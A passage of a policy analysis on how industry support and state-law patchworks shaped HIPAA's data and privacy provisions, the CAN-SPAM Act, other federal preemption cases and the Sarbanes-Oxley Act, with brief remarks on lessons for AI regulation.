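The Bush administration sent Congress a bill on electronic claims in June 1992, according to HHS. Another bill, the Health Care Information Modernization and Security Act of 1993, followed in September 1993 and had 25 cosponsors, 17 of them Republicans, according to ProPublica. President Clinton's plan to overhaul health insurance also contained provisions for electronic data, but it failed in 1994, and none of these proposals became law.

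David Hobson, an Ohio Republican, tried again in June 1995 with Thomas Sawyer, an Ohio Democrat. Hobson told the House that the private and public sectors had developed the bill together over several years (Hobson 1995, *The Health Information Modernization and Security Act*). Senators Christopher Bond and Joseph Lieberman, one from each party, introduced the same text in the Senate. The House bill went to committee, and ProPublica lists no major action on it after that month.

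Hobson's bill, the *Health Information Modernization and Security Act*, begins with a purpose clause about improving Medicare, Medicaid and the efficiency of the health care system through electronic health information. HIPAA has a nearly identical clause at the start of its subtitle on "administrative simplification," which covers data standards. A 1996 U.S. House committee report shows that the committee had placed the subtitle in a larger insurance bill, directly after provisions on health care fraud.

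The larger bill aimed to help workers keep health insurance between jobs. It limited how long an employer's health plan could refuse to cover an illness that a new employee already had, and it gave many people who lost group coverage a right to buy an individual policy. The idea was popular. Senators Nancy Kassebaum, a Republican, and Edward Kennedy, a Democrat, sponsored the Senate version. The House approved the final bill 421 to 2 and the Senate 98 to 0, and Clinton signed it on August 21, 1996.

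Many insurers opposed those provisions. The Health Insurance Association of America had helped design one part of HIPAA as a founding member of WEDI, but it tried to remove the right to an individual policy. It warned that this right would raise premiums for everyone who bought their own insurance. Conservative senators kept the bill off the floor for months with anonymous holds, until Clinton called for its passage in his 1996 State of the Union address.

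Business came closer to driving the passage of the data standards than of the computer crime laws. Companies asked for binding duties, which fell most heavily on insurers. HIPAA forbids insurers to refuse or delay a transaction because it is in the standard format, but it lets doctors keep using paper. The main obstacle that industry removed was technical disagreement. Congress could not have chosen among 400 formats alone, and WEDI offered a plan that both payers and providers had approved. *WEDI Hopes to Duplicate Success of its Influential 1993 Report*, an article in the trade publication Health Data Management, credits that report with spurring the provisions.

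WEDI's support was not enough to pass a law. Similar bills failed in 1992, 1994 and 1995, and the standards passed only after sponsors attached them to an insurance bill that most members wanted for other reasons. The government also wanted the standards because HHS paid for Medicare and shared the cost of Medicaid. Industry support was probably necessary to pass the data subtitle, but the insurance bill would have passed without it.

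Companies also secured a role in writing the standards. HIPAA requires the secretary to adopt standards from accredited private bodies that have consulted four groups named in the act: WEDI, the dentists' association and two billing committees. Congress exempted banks when they process payments, and it kept civil penalties low, at no more than $100 per violation and $25,000 a year for repeated violations of the same requirement.

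William Braithwaite, a physician who helped write the provisions and later worked on them at HHS, complained in a 1998 interview that someone had taken zeros off the fines in the last phase of the negotiations (Healthcare Innovation, *Doing the Right Thing*, 2014). He said some companies had since told him that they would rather pay the fines than change their computers. Congress raised the maximum fine to $1.5 million a year in 2009.

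### A deadline that Congress set for itself

Privacy was harder to settle than data formats. Braithwaite recalled that his original Senate bill had a privacy section at least as long as the one on standards, and that Congress removed it. The section returned in 1996 "for about five minutes." Members who wanted the standards did not want to lose them in an argument over medical records, but passing them without any privacy rule would have encouraged companies to computerize those records with little federal protection.

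Their compromise was a fallback deadline, which Braithwaite counted among the things that he and his colleagues had managed to get into the act. It worked as follows:

1. HHS had a year to send Congress recommendations for a privacy law. Secretary Donna Shalala delivered them in September 1997.
2. Congress then had until August 21, 1999, three years after HIPAA became law, to pass one.
3. If Congress missed that date, HHS had to write the rules itself within another six months.

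Members of Congress introduced several bills, including the *Consumer Health and Research Technology (CHART) Protection Act*, a House bill of May 1998 that would have let people inspect and copy their records and penalized improper disclosure. Members could not agree on whether federal law should displace stricter state laws, whether patients should be able to sue, or when parents could see a teenager's records. Congress missed its deadline for passing a law, and HHS proposed a rule in November 1999. HHS issued the final version in December 2000, ten months late.

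The deadline changed what would happen if Congress failed to agree. In Krehbiel's model, a blocked bill leaves the law as it is, which in 1996 would have meant no general federal privacy rule. After August 1999, blocking a bill meant HHS would write a rule, so a member who opposed every privacy bill could no longer prevent regulation by blocking them all.

This also weakened the industry's position. *Health Information Standards, Privacy, and Security* (Redhead 2001) and other summaries of HIPAA explain that any privacy rule HHS wrote under the act would leave stricter state laws in force. Companies that wanted a single national rule needed Congress to act in time, while supporters of strong state laws could wait. There is no proof that anyone delayed on purpose, but the fallback favored opponents of preemption.

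Companies had another chance to influence the rule after the department wrote it. The 2000 version required doctors and hospitals to get a patient's written consent before using health information even for routine treatment and billing. Pharmacists objected that they could not fill a prescription phoned in by a doctor until the patient came in to sign a form. In August 2002 the Bush administration made consent optional for treatment, payment and ordinary operations, and instead required providers to give patients a notice of their privacy practices. Privacy advocates considered this a serious loss. Most companies had to comply by April 2003.

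Doctors in South Carolina also challenged the fallback in court, arguing that Congress had handed its lawmaking power to HHS. In *South Carolina Medical Association v. Thompson* (2003), a federal appeals court rejected the claim, finding that HIPAA gave the department enough guidance. The court also upheld the department's decision to cover paper records as well as electronic ones, although Braithwaite had expected its authority to stop at information tied to electronic transactions.

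One of WEDI's requests, a unique health number for every individual, failed because of fears about privacy. HIPAA ordered HHS to adopt the number, but the idea caused a public outcry in 1998, including rumors of a national database of medical records. Congress has since barred the department from spending money to adopt one.

### Stricter state laws survive

HIPAA's transaction standards, which govern data formats, generally override contrary state laws, with exceptions for purposes such as preventing fraud and regulating insurance. They overrode the "quill pen" laws, which required some medical records to be on paper. By contrast, federal privacy regulations do not displace stricter state laws, according to the summary in HHS's *Administrative Simplification Language in P.L. 104-191* (1997).

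A hospital must obey both HIPAA's rules and state law when it can. If they conflict, it follows whichever protects the patient more. Since a 2002 revision, the federal rules have allowed a hospital to send a patient's diagnosis to an insurer for billing without written consent, but a hospital must still obtain consent if its state requires it. Patients in California can still sue under state law over the negligent release of their medical information, although HIPAA itself gives them no right to sue.

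The result differs from WEDI's 1993 draft in several ways, and the draft was not always the weaker of the two:

| | WEDI's draft bill | HIPAA and the privacy rule |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter state privacy laws | Displaced | Survive |
| Who must comply | Anyone handling identifiable health data electronically, including employers and life insurers | Health plans, claims clearinghouses, and providers who use electronic transactions |
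| Records covered | Electronic only | Electronic, paper and spoken |
| Lawsuits by patients | Yes, with up to $10,000 beyond actual losses for willful or grossly negligent violations | No federal right to sue |
| Largest civil penalty | $100,000, if violations were a general business practice | $25,000 a year for the same violation, before 2009 |
| Longest prison term | Two years | Ten years |
| Regulator | An agency that does not run health programs | HHS, which runs Medicare |

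If Congress had passed the draft, patients in states with weak laws would have gained a right to sue that they still lack under HIPAA, but patients in states with strong laws would have lost some of the protection that HIPAA leaves in place.

WEDI had predicted that without sufficient preemption, uneven state privacy laws would "inhibit if not prevent" the universal use of electronic exchange. That was too pessimistic, at least for claims, most of which are now electronic. Companies seem to have needed uniform formats much more than uniform privacy law, though differing state privacy laws still cost them money.

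### The delay, and the savings

HHS was supposed to adopt most of the transaction standards by February 1998, 18 months after HIPAA's passage. It published the rule in August 2000, after reading about 17,000 comments, and most companies had until October 2002 to comply. They had known the likely requirements since November 1997, when detailed guides to the formats became public. Braithwaite said in 1998 that companies waiting for the final rule were making an excuse.

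Many companies were not ready to comply. In February 2001, an HHS advisory committee heard from three industry panels about problems with implementation, according to the National Committee on Vital and Health Statistics' *Subcommittee on Standards and Security* (2001). Insurers and providers asked Congress for more time, and in December 2001 it passed the Administrative Simplification Compliance Act, which is listed in the Kentucky Cabinet for Health and Family Services' *Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act* guide. The act gave companies another year, until October 2003, if they filed a compliance plan, but it did not change the date for the privacy rule. Some companies needed even longer, and *Workgroup urges patience on HIPAA compliance* (2004) reports that WEDI was still asking HHS for patience in the spring of 2004.

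The industry asked for a mandate so that everyone would convert together, then asked to postpone it. Companies can sincerely want a common standard and still find the conversion harder than they expected. But each extension penalized companies that had prepared on time, because they had to keep supporting old formats for partners that had not.

Forecasts of the savings fell as the rules approached. *PacifiCare Joins Project to Cut Health Care Costs* (Los Angeles Times, 1993) reported that a national claims network could save between $30 billion and $137 billion a year in an $800 billion industry. The higher figure is about 17 percent of all health spending, the same share that a consulting firm estimated that year for the industry's entire administrative costs. WEDI's forecast of $42 billion covered six years, or about $7 billion a year.

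HHS forecast net savings of $29.9 billion for 2002 to 2011, about $3 billion a year, with $16.7 billion going to providers and $13.1 billion to health plans. It expected savings to exceed costs only after the second year. HHS said its estimate was lower than WEDI's because the workgroup had counted electronic transactions that HIPAA did not cover, and because electronic exchange would have grown without the law. A Minnesota survey offers some support for the second reason. It found that the share of health plans and providers using some form of electronic exchange rose from about 66 percent in 1994 to almost 79 percent in 1997, before any federal standard took effect, though Minnesota also had its own simplification law.

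HHS estimated that the privacy rule would cost $17.6 billion over ten years, which would reduce the expected savings from the standards to about $12.3 billion. Before HIPAA passed, the Congressional Budget Office had told Congress that the direct cost of the law's data mandates would be negligible, but that estimate could not include privacy rules that nobody had yet written.

Measured savings from HIPAA's standards are much harder to find than forecasts. Isolating the law's effect would require knowing how quickly the industry would have moved to electronic claims without it, and no comparable group of American insurers was outside the law. The best evidence is about savings the industry had not yet achieved. CAQH, an industry nonprofit focused on simplifying health care administration, surveyed insurers covering more than 100 million people for a 2013 index. It concluded that the industry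 could still save billions of dollars by moving six routine processes from manual to electronic transactions, and that most of the savings would go to providers.

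## Companies facing many different state laws: the spam law of 2003

In 2003, companies that advertise by email got a federal law that displaced most of the stricter state rules on their business. The Controlling the Assault of Non-Solicited Pornography and Marketing Act, usually called the CAN-SPAM Act, lets anyone advertise by email if they meet a few conditions. The marketers' main trade group opposed federal spam bills until October 2002, when it changed its position because spam was burying its members' own messages. It lobbied much harder a year later, when California was about to ban most unrequested email advertising.

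### Thirty-six state laws

Nevada passed the first state spam law in 1997, according to Senate testimony by Brightmail, a maker of spam filters (*Senate Hearing 108-968*). By the time the federal act took effect in January 2004, 36 states had spam laws. *Preemption of State Spam Laws by the Federal CAN-SPAM Act* (Ford, 2005) sorts them by type. The table also gives the number of states that let recipients sue, from *Spam Policy and the Myth of the Ungovernable Internet* (Coyne, 2026).

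| What state laws did | States | After the federal act |
|---|---|---|
| Banned a false route, sender or subject line | 32 | Survives |
| Let recipients sue | 26 | Survives for deception, on Ford's reading |
| Required a subject-line label such as "ADV" | 22 | Displaced |
| Required a way to opt out of further messages | 21 | Displaced by a federal version |
| Required the sender's contact details | 15 | Displaced by a federal version |
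| Required consent before the first message | 2 | Displaced |

Some of these rules contradicted one another. Alaska required sexually explicit advertisements to begin with "ADV:ADLT," and Arkansas required "adv:adult." An email address does not show which state its owner lives in, so a company could not send a different version to each state. The strictest state could in effect set the rule for a company's whole mailing list, whereas in the earlier example of twelve state laws, each law only added to a company's costs.

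Still, most of the differing state laws were tolerable. Bans on false information required no changes from honest advertisers, and four of the 22 label laws covered only adult content. Many marketers coped by labeling their messages as advertisements, according to Law Journal Newsletters' *Spam Gets Canned* (2003).

Lawsuits worried them more. Trevor Hughes, who spoke at the Senate hearing for 35 companies that send bulk email on behalf of others, said that after Utah let recipients bring class actions, one law firm filed hundreds of suits, and by some accounts thousands, with its own employees as plaintiffs. He said the firm sued well-known brands because real spammers were too hard to find. Trade groups later complained that courts had dismissed a third of Utah's spam suits because the defendants had not sent the messages. That is a high error rate, but most of the suits did not fail for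 that reason.

### The Direct Marketing Association changes sides

The Direct Marketing Association, a trade group with 4,700 members, testified in 2002 against a bill by Senators Conrad Burns, a Montana Republican, and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat. The US Chamber of Commerce and the National Retail Federation also opposed it. The bill had cleared the Senate Commerce Committee but never passed the Senate.

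On October 21, 2002, the DMA announced that it now wanted a federal anti-spam law, as McCullagh (2002) reported in *Direct Marketing Ass'n changes mind, wants anti-spam laws*. Jerry Cerasale, the DMA's vice president for government affairs, said that people were ignoring even legitimate companies' messages because of the get-rich-quick schemes and pornography around them. In Government Technology's *Top Marketing Lobby Clamors for Spam Law*, he predicted that the volume of spam would "swamp the medium" and make it useless for marketing. Spam grew from 8 percent of the world's email in September 2001 to 18 percent in April 2002 and more than 46 percent by July 2003, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *CAN-SPAM Act of 2003* (2003).

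California passed its consent law eleven months after the DMA's announcement, so that law cannot explain the change. At this point the marketers resembled the banks that wanted laws against hacking, because other people's misuse of a technology was hurting them.

However, *Spam Law Foe Reverses Direction* (Mark, 2002) reports that the DMA's support had conditions. A lobbyist for the group said it wanted a federal law to override the 26 state laws then in force, let companies keep emailing existing customers, and leave lawsuits to government agencies. In return, it would accept requirements for honest subject lines, a physical address in every message, and a way to unsubscribe. It still did not support any bill before Congress.

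These terms also appealed to some bulk emailers. Tom Cowles, who ran one of the world's largest bulk email companies, agreed "wholeheartedly" because he thought the rules would give his business more legitimacy. In May 2003 Ronald Scelson, a self-confessed mass spammer, told the Senate that he supported a national law because it would make his operation legal (Mark 2003, *Spammer Urges Congress to Pass Anti-Spam Law*). John Mozena, of the Coalition Against Unsolicited Commercial E-Mail, predicted that the DMA's plan might remove some scam artists but would probably increase email from companies that considered themselves legitimate.

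### What AOL and Microsoft wanted

Email providers had to pay for the extra servers, filters and customer support. By May 2003, America Online (AOL), the largest US internet provider, was blocking up to 2.4 billion spam messages a day, about 80 percent of its incoming mail, compared with 500 million a day in December 2002. Ted Leonsis, its vice chairman, told senators that spam was the most important issue AOL faced and asked for better tools to prosecute spammers, according to eWeek's *Microsoft Proposes Plan to Slam Spam*.

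Microsoft ran Hotmail and developed spam filters, but it also emailed its own customers and worried that they would miss its messages. In Microsoft's May 2003 letter to the Senate Commerce Committee, Bill Gates asked Congress to give email providers a right to sue spammers and to assure them that they could keep blocking mail. He wanted Congress to override state spam laws only if the federal law was strong, and to leave in place state laws on contracts, trespass and computer fraud, which providers were already using against spammers.

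Gates's most ambitious request was that all unsolicited advertisements carry an "ADV" label unless the sender joined a self-regulatory organization. Such an organization would be funded by industry and would write and enforce email standards under the supervision of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Rubinstein (2003), a Microsoft lawyer, explained the reasoning to a House committee in *Statement of Ira Rubinstein*. Filter makers would not bother to recognize certified senders until there were many of them, and senders would not pay for certification until filters recognized it. Insurers had described the same deadlock over claim formats. Congress left the proposal out of the act.

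The bulk email companies that Hughes represented wanted much the same things as the DMA. Hughes complained of a "crazy quilt" of state standards, backed the Burns-Wyden bill's preemption clause and opposed private lawsuits.

### California's deadline

California's 1998 law required labels and a way to opt out. On September 23, 2003, Governor Gray Davis signed a much stricter law, due to take effect on January 1, 2004. It banned unsolicited commercial email to or from the state unless the recipient had given direct consent or already did business with the sender. Recipients could sue both the advertiser and the company that sent the message for $1,000 per email, up to $1 million.

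According to Internet News' *Experts to Marketers*, the law covered newsletters with advertisements, so their publishers would have needed each reader's consent to hear from the advertiser too. Delaware already required consent, but a national company that could tell which customers lived in Delaware could give them up much more easily than its customers in California.

Chief Marketer's *California Nightmare* described email marketers as "frantic." The DMA and two advertising associations published an open letter in *Roll Call*, a newspaper that covers Capitol Hill, asking Congress to pass either of two pending bills "NOW" and warning of class actions, according to HispanicAd's *Largest U.S. Advertising & Marketing Trade Groups Urge Congress*. Consumers Union's announcement that Davis had signed the California law, *California Governor Davis Signs Anti-Spam Law* (2003), warned that Congress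 was considering weaker protections that could block tougher state laws.

The Senate Commerce Committee had approved the bill unanimously by voice vote on June 19, three months before Davis signed the California law. The Senate passed it 97 to 0 on October 22, and the House passed an amended version 392 to 5 on November 22. The Senate accepted that version three days later with some technical changes, so it went back to the House for final approval. President George W. Bush signed it on December 16.

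Even after the Senate vote, passage in time was not certain. Cerasale put the odds of a federal law before California's deadline at even.

The act's effective date is the best evidence of the deadline's influence. The committee's July version would have taken effect 120 days after becoming law, in mid-April 2004, so California's rules would have applied for three and a half months first. The final act took effect on January 1, 2004, 16 days after Bush signed it and the same day as California's law. Congress rarely gives companies so little time to comply, but these companies wanted the early date.

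### The terms of the bargain

The central concession to marketers was the opt-out rule. A company may email people who never asked to hear from it, but each message must include a return address or web link for opting out that works for at least 30 days. Once someone opts out, the sender has ten business days to stop and may not sell that person's address. These duties were generally inexpensive. The Senate committee noted that many marketers already had opt-out systems, though some industries with large affiliate networks expected significant costs.

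The act also bans deceptive subject lines and forged headers (the part of an email that shows where it came from). Each message must include a physical postal address and a notice that it is an advertisement, but the notice need not be in the subject line, which makes automatic filtering harder. The act increases penalties for spammers who use software to collect addresses from websites, guess addresses by running through a dictionary, or send mail through other people's computers. According to the Senate committee, legitimate marketers never used false headers. This part of the law therefore mostly burdened the spammers who were crowding the DMA's members out of inboxes.

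Congress did not give recipients the right to sue. The FTC and other federal agencies, state attorneys general and internet providers can sue, and a provider can claim up to $100 for each message with false sender information, or three times that for a willful violation. Ford thought Congress had probably left out the most effective enforcers, the people and businesses that received the spam. Providers bear all the cost of a lawsuit but share the benefit with every competitor whose customers were on the same spammer's list, so they sue too rarely.

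The preemption clause displaces any state law that expressly regulates commercial email, except where the law prohibits "falsity or deception in any portion of a commercial electronic mail message." The Senate committee reasoned that differing fraud laws caused no trouble for honest companies, because they were not committing fraud. More general state laws, such as those on trespass or computer crime, also survive, as Microsoft had asked.

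Ford argued that the exception leaves more state law in place than marketers assumed. Washington State, for example, lets consumers claim at least $500 for a message with a misleading subject line. Ford saw nothing in the federal act that ends such suits, because the act limits what states may prohibit but does not address how they enforce those prohibitions. If courts agree, the act freed marketers from California's consent rule but not from every private lawsuit.

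### How much business support mattered

CAN-SPAM comes closer than the computer crime laws or HIPAA to being a law that passed because of business support. Companies accepted modest but binding duties. Their support also removed an obstacle, because the trade groups that had testified against the Burns-Wyden bill in 2002 were asking for a similar one a year later.

It is less clear that the bill would have stalled without them. Voters were furious about spam, and the 97-to-0 vote suggests that few senators needed persuading. AOL and Microsoft might have been influential enough without the DMA. In *Testimony and Statement for the Record of Marc Rotenberg* (2003), Rotenberg, of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, recommended a bill with a consent rule, private lawsuits and no preemption of state law, but marketers would have strongly opposed it. State attorneys general opposed the bill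 that did pass, complaining that its loopholes left consumers with minimal protection. Business probably had more influence on the law's terms and timing than on whether Congress passed a spam law at all.

### Compliance and enforcement

Few spammers obeyed the act. MX Logic, an email security company, examined 250,000 messages seven months after it took effect and found that 1 percent complied. Coyne reports that the company found 97 percent of spam violated the act in 2004. MX Logic had a reason to stress the law's failure because it sold protection against spam, but its competitors also saw little change. Brightmail reported that spam remained at about 60 percent of the mail it handled.

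Enforcement began slowly. In March 2004, AOL, EarthLink, Microsoft and Yahoo sued several alleged spammers, and in April federal authorities charged four people in Michigan who had allegedly sold fraudulent diet products. Congress assigned the FTC to enforce the act but, as Coyne notes, gave it no additional money or staff to do so. The Congressional Budget Office had estimated that the FTC would need only about $2 million a year.

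The FTC took a more favorable view when it reviewed the act for Congress in December 2005. It concluded that the law had been effective because legitimate marketers had adopted its practices, and prosecutors and internet providers had gained another basis for suing spammers. The FTC was partly judging its own work, but its finding is compatible with MX Logic's, since established companies generally complied while the people who sent most of the spam did not. Penalties on established companies have been small. In 2024 the security camera company Verkada agreed to pay $2.95 million, then the FTC's largest penalty under the act, for allegedly sending promotional emails that gave no way to opt out or that went to people who had asked it to stop.

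### The charge that the law legalized spam

Opponents at the time joked that Congress had passed the "YOU-CAN-SPAM Act." Coyne argues that the act gave unsolicited advertising legal legitimacy and ended the states' experiments with stronger rules. The opt-out rule relies on people discouraging unwanted mail by refusing it, which works badly when sending another million messages costs almost nothing and each recipient must refuse each sender separately. Congress had already set a stricter precedent in 1991, when it banned most unsolicited advertising by fax. Coyne also sees the AI industry repeating the marketers' complaint about a patchwork in its campaign against state laws.

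The industry answered that a stricter rule would not have reduced spam. Hughes told the Senate that spammers ignored the existing state laws and would ignore a consent rule too. Some evidence from Europe supported this. A consent rule was due to apply across the European Union by October 2003, and Brightmail testified that some member countries had already adopted it and that Europeans were still receiving more and more spam.

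Both arguments have merit because they concern different senders. A consent rule would have stopped many unrequested messages from law-abiding companies, and in that sense Congress did legalize a kind of spam that California was about to ban. But without far stronger enforcement, the rule would have done little about the fraudulent messages that made up most of the problem.

A national law also has trouble reaching foreign senders, though it is unclear how many there were. Brightmail told the Senate that about 90 percent of spam was untraceable and that only 11 percent appeared to come from North America. But American spammers often routed mail through badly configured computers abroad. In 2004 one security company traced 86 percent of spam to the United States, and another traced 43 percent. Ford cites estimates that most spam came from fewer than 200 sources, which a well-funded enforcer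 might have pursued. AOL saw a 10 percent rise in spam from overseas, which suggests that some senders were moving beyond the law's reach.

Filtering has done more for ordinary users than the law has. AOL blocked 500 billion messages in 2003, more than 40 a day for each user. The act helped a little by confirming that providers could keep filtering, which Microsoft had also requested. Spam is still nearly half of all email, about 160 billion messages a day by Coyne's figures, so its share has hardly changed since 2003. Filters now catch much of it, but providers still pay to carry and sort it.

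### Cars, nutrition labels and genetically modified food

Industries before marketing had also turned to Congress when states began to regulate them. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) examines how Congress divided power with the states over earlier technologies, and three of its cases closely resemble CAN-SPAM.

California set the first US limits on car emissions in the early 1960s because of smog over Los Angeles. Carmakers opposed the limits, then argued that California was a special case that other states didn't need to follow. They asked for national standards only when New York, Pennsylvania and other states began considering their own rules. In 1965 Congress authorized federal emissions rules, and in 1967 it overrode state rules but let California seek waivers to keep its own. This left carmakers with at most two standards, which they could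 manage, instead of many, which they could not.

Food manufacturers did the same in the late 1980s, when many states were considering laws on nutrition labels. The George H. W. Bush administration doubted that preemption was necessary, and state officials feared weak federal rules and distant enforcement. Congress settled the matter in 1990 with tough rules that states could enforce but not change.

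A single state's law was enough to bring about a federal standard for labeling genetically modified food. Vermont passed a labeling law in 2014, and less than a month after it took effect in 2016, President Obama signed a much weaker federal standard that barred state labeling rules. Companies feared that other states would follow Vermont. Connecticut and Maine had passed laws that would take effect once enough other states acted, and about half the states had bills or ballot measures pending.

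| Subject | What alarmed the industry | Strength of the federal rule | What states kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car emissions, 1965–1967 | Other states copying California | Federal emissions standards | California could seek a waiver |
| Nutrition labels, 1990 | Many state bills at once | Tough | Power to enforce the federal rules |
| Spam, 2003 | California's consent rule | Weaker than the strictest state laws | Laws against deception, and power to sue under the federal act |
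| Genetically modified food, 2016 | Vermont's law and its possible imitators | Much weaker than Vermont's | No labeling rules of their own |

Fu and Phillips-Robins conclude that federal action is most likely when supporters of regulation can compromise with an industry that fears multiplying state requirements more than any single federal rule. The best time for Congress to act is after conflicting state laws have begun to spread but before they are entrenched. When Congress has displaced state laws, it has usually put a federal rule in their place, and it has rarely taken over a whole subject.

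The four cases support this account of when industries ask for a federal law. The car industry is a particularly good example because it changed its request as more states acted. The cases are weaker evidence that asking works, because they are all cases in which Congress acted. Health companies wanted a single federal privacy rule at least as much, but Congress never passed one.

The federal rules also varied greatly in quality. Determined sponsors in Congress wanted tough rules on nutrition labels, and they used the industry's wish for uniformity to get them. The marketers of 2003 had a deadline too, so supporters of a consent rule or private lawsuits could have threatened to let January 1 pass without a federal law. Marketers would then have had to bargain while California's law was in force.

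## Investors who stopped trusting company accounts: the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 regulates company accounts and auditors rather than a technology, but it is relevant to the politics of technology regulation because people often credit the financial sector with getting it passed. Pension funds and other investors had lost heavily on companies with false accounts, and many wanted stricter rules. But the bill was stuck in the Senate until a second huge accounting scandal broke in June 2002, and many companies kept opposing its rules after it became law.

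### Oxley's bill and Sarbanes's bill

Enron, a Texas energy trader that investors had admired, restated several years of earnings in the fall of 2001 and went bankrupt that December. It had used partnerships to keep debts and losses off its books. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts while earning large consulting fees from Enron. Ten congressional committees held more than forty hearings on the collapse, according to *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (Romano, 2005), a hostile but very detailed history of the law.

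In February 2002, Representative Michael Oxley, an Ohio Republican, introduced a bill to create a new regulator for auditors, leaving its design to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the agency that oversees US stock markets. The bill would also have added two services to the SEC's list of consulting work that auditors could not sell to companies they audited. The SEC's chairman, Harvey Pitt, had once been a lawyer for the accounting profession and had discussed his plans with it, and accountants supported the bill. The House passed it 334 to 90 on April 24, after rejecting a tougher Democratic version 219 to 202.

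Senator Paul Sarbanes, a Maryland Democrat who chaired the Banking Committee, wanted to write the regulator's powers into the law and ban a longer list of consulting services. Democrats had a majority of one, so a bill that left the committee on a party-line vote would probably have failed on the floor. Committee Republicans filed more than a hundred amendments, most of them from Phil Gramm of Texas.

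Sarbanes needed until the end of May to satisfy his own party, and he gave up a provision on how companies account for stock options. He then made a deal with Michael Enzi, the only certified public accountant in the Senate, who had sponsored the Republican alternative. Enzi wanted accountants on the new board, and the revised bill allowed up to two. The committee approved it 17 to 4 on June 18, with six of its ten Republicans in favor.

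Even then, the majority leader, Tom Daschle, could at best try for a vote after the August recess. Opponents thought the pressure for reform from Enron's collapse had faded.

### WorldCom

In late June the telephone company WorldCom disclosed that it had recorded $3.8 billion of ordinary running costs as investments, which made losses look like profits. Daschle now predicted 80 votes for the Sarbanes bill and moved it up to July. Gramm still disliked the bill but stopped trying to keep it off the floor.

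Senators brought 94 amendments, and Gramm estimated that debating them all could take three or four months. Republican leaders agreed to cloture, which cut off most of the amendments. They hoped to get a milder law from the conference committee, where members of both chambers settle the differences between their bills. The Senate passed the bill on July 15.

The Republicans' plan failed because the news got worse. WorldCom filed for bankruptcy over a weekend in July, and days later, on July 23, the S&P 500 share index hit its low for the month, more than a third below its level a year earlier. The conference committee then adopted a text almost identical to the Senate's. Both chambers approved it on July 25, the House with three votes against and the Senate by 99 to 0. Compliance Week attributes this support largely to a wish to do something, anything, to calm investors. President George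 W. Bush signed the bill on July 30, five weeks after WorldCom's disclosure.

From January to July 2002, the main evening news programs ran 613 stories on business, and 471 of them were about corporate scandals. In the same months of 2001, 52 of 489 business stories were about scandals. Gallup found in June 2002 that 20 percent of Americans had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in big business, the lowest share since at least 1990.

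In Krehbiel's model, sponsors win over a reluctant senator by softening the bill. Sarbanes did this for Enzi in June. The bill hardly changed in July, but voting against it had become politically dangerous, with an election four months away.

### What the act requires

Before 2002, states licensed auditors, and a part-time board dominated by the large audit firms supervised them. The act replaced that board with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private nonprofit with five full-time directors appointed by the SEC. The PCAOB registers the firms that audit public companies, writes auditing standards, inspects the firms' work and punishes violations. Fees from companies and audit firms fund it, so it does not need money from Congress each year. *SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014), a review of more than 120 studies of the act, put its staff at over 600 and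 its annual budget at $180 million, about a sixth of the SEC's. Accountants can fill only two of the five seats, so the industry has less control than it would in a self-regulatory organization like the one for brokers. Some people now propose that kind of organization for AI.

The act also limits what auditors can sell to the companies they audit. Consulting and other non-audit work made up about 51 percent of auditors' fees from those companies in 2002 and about 21 percent by 2005.

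A company's chief executive and chief financial officer must personally certify that its financial reports contain no important false statements, that they have evaluated the company's controls, and that they have told the board's audit committee about any serious weaknesses. An officer who knowingly makes a false certification commits a crime. Officers had always signed the annual report, and they were already liable for knowingly filing a false one and for inadequate controls. The act added the duties to evaluate the controls and disclose their weaknesses, and the specific criminal penalty.

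Section 404 caused the most trouble. Internal controls are the checks that stop employees from stealing money or falsifying records, such as a rule that one person orders goods and another approves the payment. A 1977 law on foreign bribery already required public companies to have adequate controls. Section 404 added two steps:

1. Management assesses the controls each year and publishes the result.
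2. The outside auditor examines the controls and reports whether management's assessment is right.

This led auditors to examine company computer systems, although the section does not mention computers. If an accounting program lets the same clerk add a new supplier and approve payments, the clerk can invent a supplier and pay himself. An auditor needs to know who has access to which functions, whether the system records changes, and whether a programmer can alter the software without someone else's approval. Companies had to document these controls and keep evidence that they worked all year.

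The law requires a company only to disclose a weakness, not to fix it, and relies on investors to press for the fix. Share prices fell by an average of 0.95 percent when companies disclosed serious weaknesses, according to one of the studies that Coates and Srinivasan reviewed. Of 733 companies that disclosed one in the three years to 2006, 59 percent fixed it within a year, but 30 percent still reported it after three years.

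The disclosures also missed many problems. Only about a third of the companies that later made a major correction to their accounts had reported a weakness beforehand. Those that had not were less likely to face lawsuits and SEC penalties afterwards, perhaps because their managers could more plausibly say they had not known. Anyone designing an audit duty for AI developers would have to deal with the same incentive not to report.

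### Accountants, executives and pension funds

The accounting firms had the most to lose. In 2000, with help from members of both parties in Congress, they had defeated an attempt by Arthur Levitt, then SEC chairman, to stop auditors from selling consulting services to their audit clients. After Enron they accepted the milder House bill but opposed the Senate's longer list of banned services. Their lobbying "effectively stopped the day WorldCom hit," according to a *Legal Times* report that Romano quotes.

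The rest of business was divided. The US Chamber of Commerce, most of whose members are small companies, opposed the Senate bill. It objected to the ban on consulting and to the new regulator, which it thought would duplicate the SEC's work. It backed an amendment by Gramm that would have let the regulator exempt small businesses from the consulting ban, and it opposed giving shareholders more time to sue over fraud. It later supported some duties, including certification by executives, which had worried its president in June.

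The Business Roundtable, which represents the heads of large corporations, supported the Senate bill. Romano suggests that large companies could bear the costs more easily than small ones, and that because the scandals had happened at large companies, other large companies wanted to set themselves apart. Both explanations seem plausible, and both could be true even if the Roundtable's members had not wanted the law before the scandals. Franklin Raines, who spoke for the Roundtable at a House hearing, ran the mortgage company Fannie Mae, which later had to correct several years of its own earnings.

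Institutional investors, such as pension funds, wanted stricter rules than executives did. Sarah Teslik, director of the Council of Institutional Investors, told senators that chief executives should have to sign their accounts for the same reason people sign their tax returns. She wanted two-thirds of every company's directors to be independent of management. The teachers' pension fund TIAA-CREF and the California public employees' fund CalPERS also sent witnesses to Congress.

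But the investors did not write the law. Only two of the 39 witnesses before Sarbanes's committee represented institutional investors, while ten were current or former federal officials and none came from a business group. The strict rules on auditors were largely those Levitt had failed to obtain in 2000. Lynn Turner, his former chief accountant, was the first witness to recommend that executives certify the accounts. The investors' witnesses wanted companies to disclose loans to executives, and Teslik warned that a ban would get "very messy," but the Senate banned the loans.

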